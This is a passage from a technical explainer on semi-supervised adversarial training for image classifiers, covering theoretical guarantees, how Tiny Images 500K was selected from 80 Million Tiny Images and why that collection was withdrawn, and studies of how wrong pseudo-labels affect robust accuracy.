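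| Training data for the classifier | Margin m | Attack a | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true label (the teacher) | 1.00 | 1.99 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 pseudo-labels | 2.12 | 2.00 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 10 true labels | 3.02 | 2.00 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 100 pseudo-labels | 5.65 | 2.02 | Practically 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 true labels | 7.07 | 2.06 | Practically 0 | 0.00003% |

The attack subtracts nearly the same amount in every row, so the gain in robustness comes almost entirely from the margin. With 100 unlabeled points, the failure rate on attacked inputs falls from 84% for the teacher to about one in 7,000 for the student. True labels do better still. Multiplying the signal by γ has the same effect as keeping a fraction γ² of the sample. Here γ² is about 0.46, so 100 pseudo-labels are as useful as about 46 true labels.

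The robust error is much less predictable with small samples. With ten pseudo-labels, it is about 32% if one is wrong and about 77% if three are wrong.

The example is too small for the impossibility theorem to apply. With n₀ = 1 and ε = 0.25, the lower bound rules out learning from a single label only when d is above roughly 3.8 million. The 84% is therefore the error of the averaging rule, and the theorem doesn't rule out a better method that uses the same label. The guarantee for self-training overestimates how much unlabeled data is needed, since its formula gives 1,800 points where 100 are plenty.

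### Finding the direction before the labels

Zhai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without pseudo-labels. They look for the direction v, of length 1, along which the unlabeled points are most spread out:

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v^\top x_i\right)^2$$

This is the first principal component of the data. Squaring makes the labels irrelevant, because a point and its mirror image contribute the same amount. The average squared value is σ² along any direction perpendicular to μ, but σ² + d along μ. In the worked example these are 100 and 10,100, so the direction of μ stands out once there are enough points.

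Three lemmas complete the proof. The first is that, with enough unlabeled points, v is close to the direction of either μ or −μ, so the unlabeled data supply the d − 1 numbers that describe a direction up to its sign. The second is that a single labeled point determines the sign, which is one bit, because the point almost certainly lies on the side of its own class. The third is that any weights close enough to the direction of μ have a small robust error.

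Their theorem requires a number of unlabeled points proportional to d, compared with √d for self-training at a fixed radius. They show that this many points is enough but don't show that the method needs them all. The constants are also loose; in the worked example, the first lemma would require about 1.65 million points.

### Guarantees that hold for any distribution

Two Gaussian clouds are a very convenient case. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) studies what unlabeled data can do when nothing is known about the distribution. It uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, where the goal is to find sample sizes that guarantee low error with high probability for any data distribution.

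The usual measure of difficulty in this framework is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible combination. Attias and colleagues use a robust version in which a classifier must give the same label to a point and to every permitted alteration of it. This requirement is harder to meet, so the robust dimension is never larger than the ordinary one and can be far smaller. For linear classifiers on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, with attacks of l2 length γ, the robust dimension is 1/γ² and the ordinary one is d + 1. At γ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the robust dimension is 100 and the ordinary one is 10,001.

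Their algorithm closely follows the steps of robust self-training. If some classifier in the family has zero robust error, the number of labels needed depends only on the robust dimension, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs about as many unlabeled points as a fully supervised method would need labeled ones. Robust learning from labels alone can require arbitrarily many more labels, so the saving is not limited to the Gaussian model.

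The proof divides the permitted error r into three equal parts. The teacher may mislabel r/3 of the points, so a perfect classifier would disagree with the pseudo-labels on r/3 of them. The robust learner may do worse than that by another r/3, which brings its robust error against the pseudo-labels to at most 2r/3. Since the pseudo-labels are wrong on r/3 of the points, its robust error against the true labels is at most r.

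The guarantee is much weaker if every classifier in the family makes some robust errors. If the best one has a robust error of η, the same argument only guarantees an error of at most 3η + r, which is above 90% when η is 30%. Part of this weakening is unavoidable, because Attias and colleagues proved that getting within r of the best classifier can take as many labels as a lower bound for fully supervised learning, even with unlimited unlabeled data. No known network comes near zero robust error on photographs, so the theory doesn't guarantee that unlabeled images can fully replace labeled ones there.

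*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) instead uses the unlabeled points to build a finite list of classifiers and the labeled points to choose from it. For each labeling of the unlabeled points that some classifier in the family can fit robustly, the algorithm keeps one such classifier. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of unlabeled points, but trying every possible labeling is infeasible for a neural network. The guarantee also compares the result with classifiers that withstand slightly larger changes than the attacker can make.

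Two results from 2026 seem at first to contradict the Gaussian model. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that robust learning needs a number of labeled samples proportional to the ordinary VC dimension when a perfect robust classifier exists. The previous bound could be exponential in that dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result and extended it to cases with no perfect classifier. In the worst case over all distributions, robust learning therefore needs no more labeled samples than ordinary learning, apart from constant factors.

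In the worst case, the new bounds require on the order of 10,000 labels for linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions, with or without an attacker. Far fewer are enough in the worked Gaussian example, where one label gives 84% clean accuracy and a hundred give near-perfect robust accuracy. The structure of the data makes both tasks much easier, but it helps ordinary learning more. Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast their result with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs extra labels for a specific distribution.

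The new results also reduce the number of unlabeled points needed for semi-supervised learning, because the algorithm of Attias and colleagues can use any supervised robust learner in its final stage. But these learners train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting. Montasser proved that the number of classifiers may have to grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Robust self-training produces a single network, and a single robustly trained classifier can fail no matter how much data it is trained on.

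### Where real images depart from the model

Self-training works in the Gaussian model only if the teacher is better than chance. At 50% accuracy, γ is zero, and averaging any number of pseudo-labeled points yields only noise. At 60%, γ is 0.2, so 25 pseudo-labels provide as much information as one true label. An ordinary teacher on CIFAR-10 easily meets this condition.

The model also makes the teacher's mistakes unusually harmless. They tilt the student's weights slightly towards the teacher's, and averaging more points does not remove this tilt. In the worked example, the tilt is spread over 10,000 dimensions and lowers the margin only from 10 to about 9.98. A teacher for photographs, by contrast, may consistently mistake one kind of cat for a dog. Such mistakes share visible features, so a flexible network can learn those features as if they belonged to the dog class, and more images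 of the same kind would reinforce the error.

The least realistic assumption is that one direction, μ, determines both clean and robust accuracy. A classifier that finds μ accurately enough is robust without adversarial training, which neither the teacher nor the student in these proofs uses. On real images, however, the CIFAR-10 student that Carmon and colleagues trained with an ordinary loss had 96.4% clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. The Gaussian model can explain why a robust learner benefits from more inputs, but not why the student needs a robust loss to gain robustness from them.

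The size of the gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. One sample is again enough for clean accuracy, while linear classifiers need many more for robustness. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying undoes every change smaller than 1, so one sample is then enough for robustness too. Adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

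Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in both of these simple models, additional samples can widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it.

These theorems assume that the unlabeled points come from the same distribution as the test data, but many images collected from the web show none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training in the Gaussian model can still succeed when the unlabeled data includes such irrelevant points, though it needs more data.

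## How the 500,000 images were selected from 80 Million Tiny Images

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, but most images in the full collection do not belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Both groups that extended CIFAR-10 in 2019 therefore needed an automatic way to find relevant images, and the differences between their procedures affect the results.

### A collection built from search results

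Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2007) described the collection in *Tiny images*. They gathered pictures through image search engines and stored each one in color at 32 × 32 pixels. They chose this size because people recognize scenes about as well at it as in photographs with millions of pixels. The search terms were nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The collection has 79,302,017 images from searches for about 75,000 words. Nobody checked by hand whether each image matched its search word.

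The search words are poor labels. Carmon and colleagues looked at random images whose search words also occur in CIFAR-10 and found only a weak connection between an image's search word and its class. The people who labeled CIFAR-10 also followed stricter rules than any search engine. Uesato and colleagues note that the labelers rejected line drawings, for example, and pictures with more than one instance of the object.

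### Selection with an eleven-class network

Carmon and colleagues trained an eleven-class network to recognize images that look as if they belong in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 training set provided the examples of the ten original classes. For the eleventh class, "other", they drew one million images at random from the 78,712,306 whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10.

The network was a Wide ResNet 28-10, the same architecture as the teacher and student. Each training batch contained 128 CIFAR-10 images (about 13 per class) and 128 "other" images. Multiplying the loss on the "other" images by 0.1 made that class count about as much as each CIFAR-10 class.

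The network correctly identified the source of 93.8% of the images in a mixture of CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 new images from the "other" group. Carmon and colleagues took this version of the network from before the end of training because accuracy had started to fall. Their choice made slight use of the test set, but only to judge whether an image came from CIFAR-10, not which class it showed.

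An accuracy of 93.8% is less impressive when nearly all the candidates are irrelevant. If the network wrongly accepted 6.2% of 65 million images, that would be about four million, eight times as many as Carmon and colleagues wanted. Some of these would be relevant, since a search for an unrelated word can return a good photograph of a dog. Even so, keeping every image the network accepted would have produced a much worse dataset than keeping only the ones it was most confident about.

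Before choosing any images, Carmon and colleagues removed those that were too similar to any of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They measured similarity as the l2 distance over all 3,072 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, and discarded any image closer than 2000/255 to a test image. Two images at exactly this distance have a root-mean-square difference of about 36 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the rule is very cautious. It removed about 13.5 million images, or 17% of the collection. That is more than 1,300 for every test image, so most were presumably different pictures with similar colors and brightness. The team confirmed by eye that images beyond the limit differed substantially from the test images.

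This left 65,807,640 candidates. For each of the ten classes, they took the 50,000 images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The resulting set, Tiny Images 500K, contains less than 1% of the candidates.

The pseudo-labels came from the teacher, a network separate from the selection network, with 96.0% clean accuracy. The teacher has no "other" class, so it gives every image one of the ten labels, even if the image shows none of the ten classes. The two networks can also assign an image to different classes, so the number of pseudo-labels per class may differ from 50,000.

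### The false frogs and deer

Carmon and colleagues published a random sample of the selected images, arranged by the class that the selection network had predicted. Many of the images classed as frogs or deer show neither animal. The collection may contain too few of these animals. When Uesato and colleagues searched it by keyword, they found about a million images for words meaning some kind of dog, but only about 50,000 for deer or frogs. With a quota of 50,000 per class, the selection includes less and less convincing images once the good ones run out. The selection network could also find frogs under unrelated search words, but apparently not enough of them.

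Carmon and colleagues estimated that 90 to 95% of the selected images were relevant, so between 25,000 and 50,000 probably show none of the ten classes. They thought more careful tuning of the selection network would give cleaner data, but decided against it for two reasons. Keeping some irrelevant images makes the experiment more like other uses of the method, where the data will also be imperfect. They also wanted a fair comparison with TRADES, so they avoided using a more advanced network or training technique for selection than for the student.

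### Selection by search word

For each CIFAR-10 class, Uesato and colleagues kept the images whose search word was a more specific term for that class in WordNet, as "beagle" is for "dog". This left about two million images. They then ran an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, also a Wide ResNet 28-10, with 96.0% clean accuracy, and recorded the probability it gave to the class indicated by the search word. They discarded images with a probability below 0.5 and ranked the rest. They took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class to make sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 images.

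An image had to pass both tests, so each could exclude images that the other wrongly accepted. A classifier trained on only ten classes may label a photograph of a garden shed as a truck with high confidence, but a search for trucks is unlikely to return that photograph. The same search may well return a company logo, which the classifier might reject. By contrast, Carmon and colleagues used search words only to find examples of the "other" class, and relied on that class to exclude sheds and logos.

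Relying on search words excludes any relevant image that came from a different search. For the largest set, some classes had fewer than 50,000 images that passed both tests, so Uesato and colleagues repeated randomly chosen images to keep the classes equal in size. A repeated image gives its class more weight in training but adds no new information. Uesato and colleagues got better results with 200,000 images than with 500,000, and attributed this to the larger number of irrelevant images in the bigger set. They had not tried other ways of filtering the collection, and called better procedures for using uncurated data an important and neglected subject.

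### Near-copies of the test images

The same photograph can appear on many websites with slightly different cropping or compression, so removing the CIFAR-10 images themselves from the larger collection may leave copies of test images behind. If these copies end up in the training data, they can considerably inflate robust accuracy on the test set, because adversarially trained networks are far more robust on images they have trained on than on new ones.

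Uesato and colleagues could measure this effect because they had made the mistake themselves, removing only exact duplicates of the test images for the first version of their paper. They later removed near-duplicates too, using GIST descriptors, lists of numbers that summarize the overall layout of a scene. The collection included a descriptor for every image. They discarded every image within a distance of 0.28 of its nearest test image, about one million in all, then looked at a random sample of images beside their nearest neighbors to check for remaining copies.

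Robust accuracy was roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher across all the experiments in the first version. That difference is large compared with some of the paper's gains. With the corrected data and a network of the same depth as the published TRADES model, the best result was only 0.77 points above TRADES under the MultiTargeted attack. Leaving the near-copies in could have more than doubled that advantage.

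The two groups' filters probably catch different copies. Cropping a photograph so that everything shifts a few pixels to the left can make the pixel-by-pixel distance large, but it changes a summary of the layout much less. The pixel-based filter of Carmon and colleagues partly makes up for this with a generous limit, and it removed more than ten times as many images as the other filter.

### Labels hidden in the selection

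Nobody labeled Tiny Images 500K by hand, but the network that selected the images was trained using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. This is harmless in the main experiments, where the student trains on the same labels, but it matters when testing how few labels the method needs.

In one experiment, Carmon and colleagues kept only 2,000 to 32,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels, trained a new teacher on them, and used it to label the rest of CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images 500K. With 8,000 labels, the student was about as robust as the best network trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. But they had already used the labels they set aside to help choose the 500,000 images.

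They acknowledge the problem and give two replies. The first is that the selection network simulates a situation in which most of the unlabeled data is relevant to begin with, so the experiment measures, as intended, how the number of labels affects the student through the quality of the pseudo-labels. The second is that a slightly worse selection network, trained on fewer labels, should not change the results much. In another experiment, they replaced part of Tiny Images 500K with random images from the larger collection, and the student did nearly as well when 80% of the original set remained as it did with the full set.

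The first reply is convincing for many practical uses. A company classifying parts on an assembly line can collect unlabeled photographs from a camera above the line, and nearly all of them will be relevant without any selection. The second reply is weaker, because a network trained on 2,000 labels could be much worse at selecting images, and Carmon and colleagues did not repeat the selection with fewer labels. Their result therefore supports the claim that 8,000 labels are enough when a relevant pool of images already exists, but it doesn't establish that someone with 8,000 labels and 80 million miscellaneous web images could do equally well.

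The same objection applies to an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues combined 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels with images from their 200,000-image set. The classifier that ranked those images was trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, and the search words gave further information about the classes. They call their data uncurated, which is accurate for 80 Million Tiny Images but less so for the subsets they trained on.

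### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In June 2020, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) audited several collections used in computer vision. It focused on ImageNet but also examined the categories of 80 Million Tiny Images, which nobody had audited before. WordNet's nouns include racist and misogynistic slurs, and the automated searches had treated these like any other noun, so the collection contained photographs of people labeled with slurs. Nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and others were sexual photographs of women taken without their consent. Prabhu and Birhane also objected to how the images were collected. By the creators' estimate, 23% of the images have people in them, and none of those people had agreed to be included.

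The creators took the collection offline at the end of June. In a statement that The Next Web (2020) reproduced, they apologized and traced the offensive categories to the automated use of WordNet. They said they could not repair the collection because it was so large, and its images so small, that even manual inspection would not guarantee the removal of everything offensive. They wrote that it "will not be put back online". They also asked researchers to stop using it and delete any downloaded copies, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*.

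Tiny Images 500K avoids the worst of these problems because its labels are the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all animals or vehicles, and the original search words are not used in training. But the selection did not remove images containing people, and half a million tiny images are still too many to inspect reliably. A strict reading of the request to delete copies would include both this subset and CIFAR-10, which remains a standard benchmark.

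The withdrawal did not directly affect the selected images, because neither group had relied on the creators' website to distribute them. Carmon and colleagues direct readers to GitHub and CodaLab for the data, and Uesato and colleagues released all three of their sets on GitHub. Copies of the full collection also survive. The documentation for pytorch-ood, a library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, links to a mirror on archive.org in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, with a warning that the creators discourage its use.

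Anyone who has the 500,000-image file can therefore train a new student on the same data. Repeating or improving the selection requires the full collection, for example to test a different selection network, filter out near-copies more strictly or look for more frog images. Gowal, Qin and colleagues also needed the full collection to make new subsets in 2020. Researchers who want to do this now have to use an unofficial copy, against the creators' wishes.

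Comparisons between methods also depend on where the extra images came from. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues point out in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that networks trained with images from 80 Million Tiny Images are considerably more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Comparing scores between these two groups of networks is therefore a poor way to compare training methods. They tried to close the gap using images from generative models trained only on the original training set. Other researchers have collected new images from the web, as in the Cheap-10 dataset. Two research teams each selected 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but even these sets are not interchangeable, since one contains repeated images and the other contains tens of thousands that show none of the classes. Researchers can attribute a gain to a new loss or a larger network only if they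 keep the extra images the same.

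## Teacher accuracy and wrong pseudo-labels

Any teacher mislabels some of the unlabeled images, and the student then trains on those mistakes as if they were correct. The mistakes barely reduce robust accuracy when the teacher is accurate and the dataset is easy. They reduce it more when labels are scarce or the classes are hard to tell apart, and researchers disagree about how much.

### Pseudo-labels and true labels on SVHN

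The most direct way to measure how much wrong pseudo-labels hurt is to train two students on the same images, one with pseudo-labels and one with true labels. This is possible on SVHN because its 531,000 extra images come with labels. Carmon and colleagues trained a teacher on the 73,000 core images, hid the labels of the extra images and had the teacher predict them. The teacher had 96.6% clean accuracy on the test set. It mislabeled only 1.6% of the extra images, which are easier than the test images.

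They then trained three networks using TRADES at a radius of 4/255 and tested them against a 100-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Training data | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled images | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| The same images and 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| All 604,000 images with true labels | 86.4% | 97.5% |

The extra images added 10.7 points of robust accuracy with pseudo-labels and 11.1 points with true labels, so pseudo-labels gave 96% of the gain from true labels. The 0.4-point difference is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

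Pseudo-labels helped ordinary training on the same images much less. They raised clean accuracy from 96.6% to 97.1%, less than a third of the gain from true labels, which raised it to 98.2%. A student trained on its teacher's labels has little opportunity to become more accurate than the teacher, but it can become far more robust because an ordinary teacher has almost no robustness.

This was an easy test, since more than 98% of the pseudo-labels were correct. Carmon and colleagues also chose a smaller radius than the usual 8/255. At 8/255, adversarial training on SVHN gave weak and inconsistent results, and the attack was still producing new errors after 1,000 steps.

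### Training with a few thousand labels

A teacher with fewer labels makes more mistakes. In the experiment of Uesato and colleagues with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, adding 32,000 unlabeled images with UAT++ raised robust accuracy under iterative FGSM from 32.5% to 54.1%. True labels for the same images raised it to 55.5%. The share of the gain that UAT++ captured without the extra labels is therefore

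$$\frac{54.1-32.5}{55.5-32.5}=\frac{21.6}{23.0}\approx 94\%$$

The paper's abstract gives this share as "over 95%" and its main text as 97.6%. The second figure is close to 54.1/55.5, the ratio of the two final accuracies. That ratio is a much more generous measure, since even the network trained without any unlabeled images would score 59% on it. The paper seems to have used the same ratio for SVHN, where Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 labeled and 60,000 unlabeled images. Robust accuracy at a radius of 0.01 rose from 66.0% to 84.4%, compared with 86.2% with all the labels. The reported 97.9% matches 84.4/86.2, but the share of the gain is 91%. Still, true labels would have added less than two points on either dataset.

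The gap widened with fewer labels. On CIFAR-10, UAT reached 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000, 3.6 and 7.8 points below the result with all the labels. Even the network with 1,000 labels was 15.2 points more robust than the one trained only on 4,000 labeled images.

Uesato and colleagues also ran short experiments with attacks limited in l2 norm. At a radius of 0.435, the unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 47.3% to 66.3%. Training with all the labels raised it to 70.3%, so the unlabeled images achieved 83% of that gain. At twice that radius, the paper reports slightly higher accuracy for UAT (55.2%) than for training with all the labels (53.9%), but the 21-point gain it reports fits only if those two figures are swapped.

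In *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) measured the robust accuracy of UAT++ on CIFAR-10 with even fewer labels, a smaller network (ResNet-18) and a stronger attack (AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255).

| Share of CIFAR-10 images with labels | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.1% | 76.3% |
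| 5% | 42.7% | 70.4% |
| 1% | 27.2% | 49.8% |
| 0.1% (about five images per class) | 11.3% | 24.9% |

Robust accuracy fell by 3.4 points from 10% to 5%, but by another 15.5 points from 5% to 1%. At 0.1%, the network was barely more robust than a classifier that gives every image the same label, which would have 10% robust accuracy.

Carmon and colleagues reduced the number of CIFAR-10 labels but trained every student on the same 550,000 images. The student with 8,000 labels roughly matched the published TRADES network, which had all 50,000 labels but no extra images. The student with 2,000 labels was only about two points worse under a tuned PGD attack. However, the full set of labels had helped to select the extra images.

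Matching TRADES is also a weak test of the pseudo-labels, because the student trained with all 50,000 labels and the same extra images beat TRADES by about seven points. Reducing the labels to 8,000 therefore lowered robust accuracy by roughly as much as the extra images had raised it. The experiment shows that unlabeled images can make up for missing labels, but the accuracy of the pseudo-labels still matters. Carmon and colleagues call the results a crude lower bound, because a teacher trained with standard semi-supervised methods would make fewer mistakes.

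### An experiment with deliberate errors

Uesato and colleagues also varied the pseudo-label error rate directly. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half, training teachers on one half and students on the other. Each student received true labels for 4,000 images and pseudo-labels for the other 16,000, and trained with UAT-FT, the version with fixed pseudo-labels and no KL term. Only the accuracy of the pseudo-labels changed between students.

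The experiments used two kinds of label errors. Random errors came from replacing a chosen share of the labels with a randomly selected wrong class. Correlated errors came from training the teacher on fewer images. Reducing the number from 20,000 to 500 raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. These errors are correlated because a weak teacher's mistakes follow patterns, such as mistaking one kind of cat for a dog.

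| | Random errors | A weak teacher's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates with nearly flat robust accuracy | 1% to 20% | 7% to 23% |
| Advantage over the best method without unlabeled images, at the highest error rate | 8.0 points | 6.3 points |

Robust accuracy fell by less than ten points even when half the pseudo-labels were randomly wrong. The true labels probably helped by lowering the overall share of wrong labels the student trained on, which was only about 38% when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

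Ordinary training can also tolerate random errors. If half of all dog photographs have a random wrong label, each of the nine wrong classes gets only 5.6% of the photographs, so "dog" is still by far the best guess. A weak teacher's errors did much more damage. Each additional percentage point of teacher error lowered an ordinary student's clean accuracy by 0.78 points, or by about 32 points as teacher error rose from 7% to 48%. When a teacher makes a mistake consistently, few other labels contradict it, so the student learns it.

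Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to what each student can learn from the unlabeled images. An ordinary student can learn only which class each image belongs to, so a wrong label makes the image useless or harmful. An adversarially trained student also learns to keep its predictions stable when an image is slightly perturbed, which does not require the right label. UAT-OT supports this explanation because it improves robust accuracy without any pseudo-labels.

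The flat stretch may also have a simpler cause. A student that copied a 77% accurate teacher perfectly could have up to 77% robust accuracy, but these networks reach only about 55% even with true labels. Many of the images the teacher mislabels are presumably difficult ones that the student would misclassify under attack anyway. Once the teacher mislabels nearly half the images, its accuracy no longer exceeds the robust accuracy the student could reach with true labels. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

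### The argument that label quality is the bottleneck

A few months later, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) argued in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* that the bottleneck is the quality of the pseudo-labels. They split CIFAR-10 into 4,000 labeled and 46,000 unlabeled images and trained a grid of small networks, varying the number of unlabeled images and the share of correct pseudo-labels. Better pseudo-labels increased both clean accuracy and accuracy under short PGD attacks. Poor ones did more harm as the number of unlabeled images grew.

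The Gaussian model predicts the opposite, but it leaves out the visible features that a teacher's mistakes on photographs can share.

Zhang and colleagues object that the teacher in robust self-training learns nothing from the unlabeled images. Their teacher, a small convolutional network trained on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, classified about 73% of the unlabeled images correctly, and more unlabeled images could not improve it. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, the teacher's accuracy was about 82%.

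Their alternative, robust co-training, trains two teachers that correct each other. Both learn from the true labels and are penalized for disagreeing about the unlabeled images. With only this penalty, the two networks become nearly identical after about 350 passes through the data and can no longer correct each other's errors. Each teacher therefore also trains on images altered to fool the other, which keeps them different. The teachers' predictions for the unlabeled images keep changing until, after 600 passes, one teacher assigns the final pseudo-labels. A student then trains on these as in robust self-training.

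Co-training raised pseudo-label accuracy to 80–90% on CIFAR-10 and 89–92% on SVHN, with better results when there were more unlabeled images. The students' clean and robust accuracy rose under both plain adversarial training and TRADES. Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with PGD attacks of five and twenty steps, which are weak by current standards.

Their findings conflict with the noise study less than their title suggests. Their original teacher mislabeled 27% of the CIFAR-10 images, slightly outside the range of error rates over which Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy barely changed. Co-training lowered the error rate to between 10% and 20%, well inside that range. The Gaussian model also predicts a benefit from fewer errors. With 27% errors, a pseudo-label provides (0.73 − 0.27)², or about 21%, as much information as a true label. With 10% errors it provides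 64%, so the same images provide about three times as much information.

Zhang and colleagues also used losses that depend heavily on the labels. Plain adversarial training has no separate stability term, and in TRADES they gave the KL term a weight of 1 instead of the usual 6. In the earlier two-class example of the TRADES loss, a wrong pseudo-label accounts for 91% of the loss with a weight of 1 and 63% with a weight of 6.

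The main disagreement is over how much a better teacher would help when roughly a fifth of the labels are wrong. UAT++ with 4,000 labels came within 1.4 points of training with all the labels, which leaves little room for improvement. But in the WSCAT experiments, a more accurate teacher added 4.2 points with the same number of labels. WSCAT was tested with AutoAttack, while Uesato and colleagues used the weaker FGSM attack in their few-label experiments, so the UAT++ results may understate the damage from wrong labels.

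Label quality matters more on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues found that raising the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 30% to around 50% lowered clean accuracy by about 30% and robust accuracy by about 20%. Such error rates are realistic, because the teachers in existing methods often get more than 45% of the pseudo-labels wrong when fewer than 10% of the CIFAR-100 images have labels. Zhang and colleagues' claim therefore fits tasks with many classes or very few labels, while the tolerance of wrong labels that Uesato and colleagues found applies to CIFAR-10 with at least a few thousand labels.

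*FrameShield* (2025) argues that wrong pseudo-labels can be even more harmful in adversarial training than in ordinary training. It studies systems that detect abnormal events in video, such as a fight on a security camera. Their training labels indicate whether a video contains an abnormal event but not when it happens, and the loss depends on a few segments selected from each video. If a segment shows an abnormal event but has the pseudo-label "normal", an attack against this label makes the segment look even more abnormal, so the loss keeps selecting it and the model fails to converge. This problem depends on a few segments being able to dominate the loss. A single error has much less influence on a CIFAR-10 student, which averages its loss over hundreds of images at a time, including many with true labels.

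### Making the student less sensitive to errors

Label smoothing is a common remedy for wrong labels. It might train the network to be 90% certain that an image shows a dog, rather than 100%, and divide the rest among the other classes. This should reduce the harm when the label is wrong. Gowal and colleagues tried it separately on the labeled CIFAR-10 images and on Tiny Images 500K, and saw no improvement in any setting. The teacher was so accurate that there may have been too few errors for smoothing to help. Smoothing also softens every label equally, including those that are almost certainly right.

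A teacher's probabilities show which labels are doubtful. Wu and colleagues propose SNORD, which trains the teacher with FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that teaches a network to give the same answer for lightly and heavily distorted copies of an unlabeled image. Suppose the teacher gives an image a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. Robust self-training would always label it a cat, but SNORD randomly picks "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, then blends the chosen label with the teacher's probabilities. The teacher also continues to train alongside the student, so the labels can improve.

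SNORD reached 90% of the robust accuracy of a fully supervised TRADES network under AutoAttack. It needed less than 0.1% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 2% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on TinyImageNet-200. Part of this gain comes from the better teacher. With the rest of the training unchanged, pseudo-labels from a semi-supervised teacher significantly improved the student on CIFAR-100.

Another approach is to limit how strongly doubtful labels affect the attack. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, first run a normal PGD attack, then move the altered image back towards the original until it satisfies a limit on the margin

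$$d(x') = \max_k s_k(x') - \sum_j \tilde y_j\, s_j(x')$$

where $s_k$ is the student's score for class k and $\tilde y_j$ is the teacher's probability for class j. Suppose there are two classes and the student's scores for an unaltered image are 0.9 and 0.1. If the teacher is certain of the first class, the margin is 0, leaving plenty of room for an attack. If the teacher gives the classes 60% and 40%, the margin is already 0.32. If it is certain of the second class, the margin is 0.8, so the method may leave the image almost unaltered. Images with doubtful or contradictory labels therefore receive weaker attacks. Ye and colleagues report better clean and robust accuracy than with earlier methods on several datasets.

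They also describe SRST-AWR, a variant of robust self-training that gives the KL term a different weight for each image. The weight is high if the student agrees with the pseudo-label on the unaltered image but not under attack:

$$w(x)=\tfrac12\sum_c \tilde y_c\,p_\theta(c\mid x)+\tfrac12\sum_c \tilde y_c\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x')\big)$$

In the example with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) before the attack and (0.6, 0.4) after it, the weight is 0.65 if the pseudo-label is the first class and 0.35 if it is the second. This weighting concentrates training on images that the student can classify but cannot yet defend against attack. But if the teacher chose the second class by mistake, the lower weight also reduces the stability training on that image. According to Uesato and colleagues, stability training is the main benefit of a mislabeled image.

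### Large pretrained models as teachers

Comparisons with true labels roughly limit how much a stronger teacher could help. On SVHN, a teacher that made no mistakes would have improved robust accuracy by about 0.4 points. A large pretrained model is therefore more likely to help where an ordinary teacher would have few labels or many classes to distinguish. Recent work has used CLIP, which is trained on images and their captions and can classify images into categories described in words.

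*Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses one CLIP model as the teacher and another as the student. The teacher receives unaltered images, while the student receives attacked versions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimizing the KL divergence. Training changes the student's prompts, which are learned inputs that steer the model. The teacher's soft labels can also change in response to the student's outputs, unlike the fixed pseudo-labels of robust self-training.

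*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes and applies a method by Schlarmann and colleagues that needs no class labels. The method uses two copies of CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. One copy stays frozen, and the other trains on attacked images to match the embeddings that the frozen copy produces for the unaltered images. The method resembles UAT-OT, except that the target comes from a fixed model instead of the student's current prediction. It avoids wrong pseudo-labels because it uses none, but if the frozen encoder confuses two kinds of object, the trained copy will learn the same confusion.

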